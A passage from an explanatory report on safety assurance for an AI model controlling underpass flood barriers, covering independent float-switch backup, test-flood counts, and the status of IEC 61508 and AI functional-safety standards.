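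Limiting the model's authority helps most. If the model and the float switch fail independently and each misses fewer than 20% of floods, fewer than 4% of floods get past both. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 17 floods in which neither fails, instead of 59. A late closure also counts as a failure of the switch, so the calculation does not hold for floods that rise too fast for the switch. Independence can't be established from these floods, so the design has to provide it through separate sensors, power and wiring.

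*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) limits its AI even further, to predicting how leaking hydrogen will spread and informing the operators. A separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. A city could likewise start by using the underpass forecast only to alert the duty officer, and give the model control of the barriers once it has a track record.

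### Safety standards in 2025 and 2026

The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, is close to its first new edition since 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC (2026), the general part clarifies how the standard relates to AI but adds few requirements and refers readers to outside guidance. The software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems (IEC, 2026). The regression testing requirements are directly relevant to a flood model that its supplier retrains every year.

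A draft scope for the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, refers to two documents about AI. The first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, for protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, and for using AI to design safety functions. The underpass barriers combine AI control with conventional protection, since they have a float switch alongside the model.

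The second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. It is meant to set requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for its part on worked examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

Standards for cars are more developed. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including how to handle inputs unlike the training data. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026) lists February proposals for new parts on definitions and general requirements. These documents don't cover road barriers, but an engineer could borrow their methods.

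A city that buys an underpass service before TS 22440 is published will have to write its own requirements into the contract. These should include the number of test floods, the sensor fault tests, and a new test after each retraining. The contract should also let the city keep its test storms secret from the supplier.
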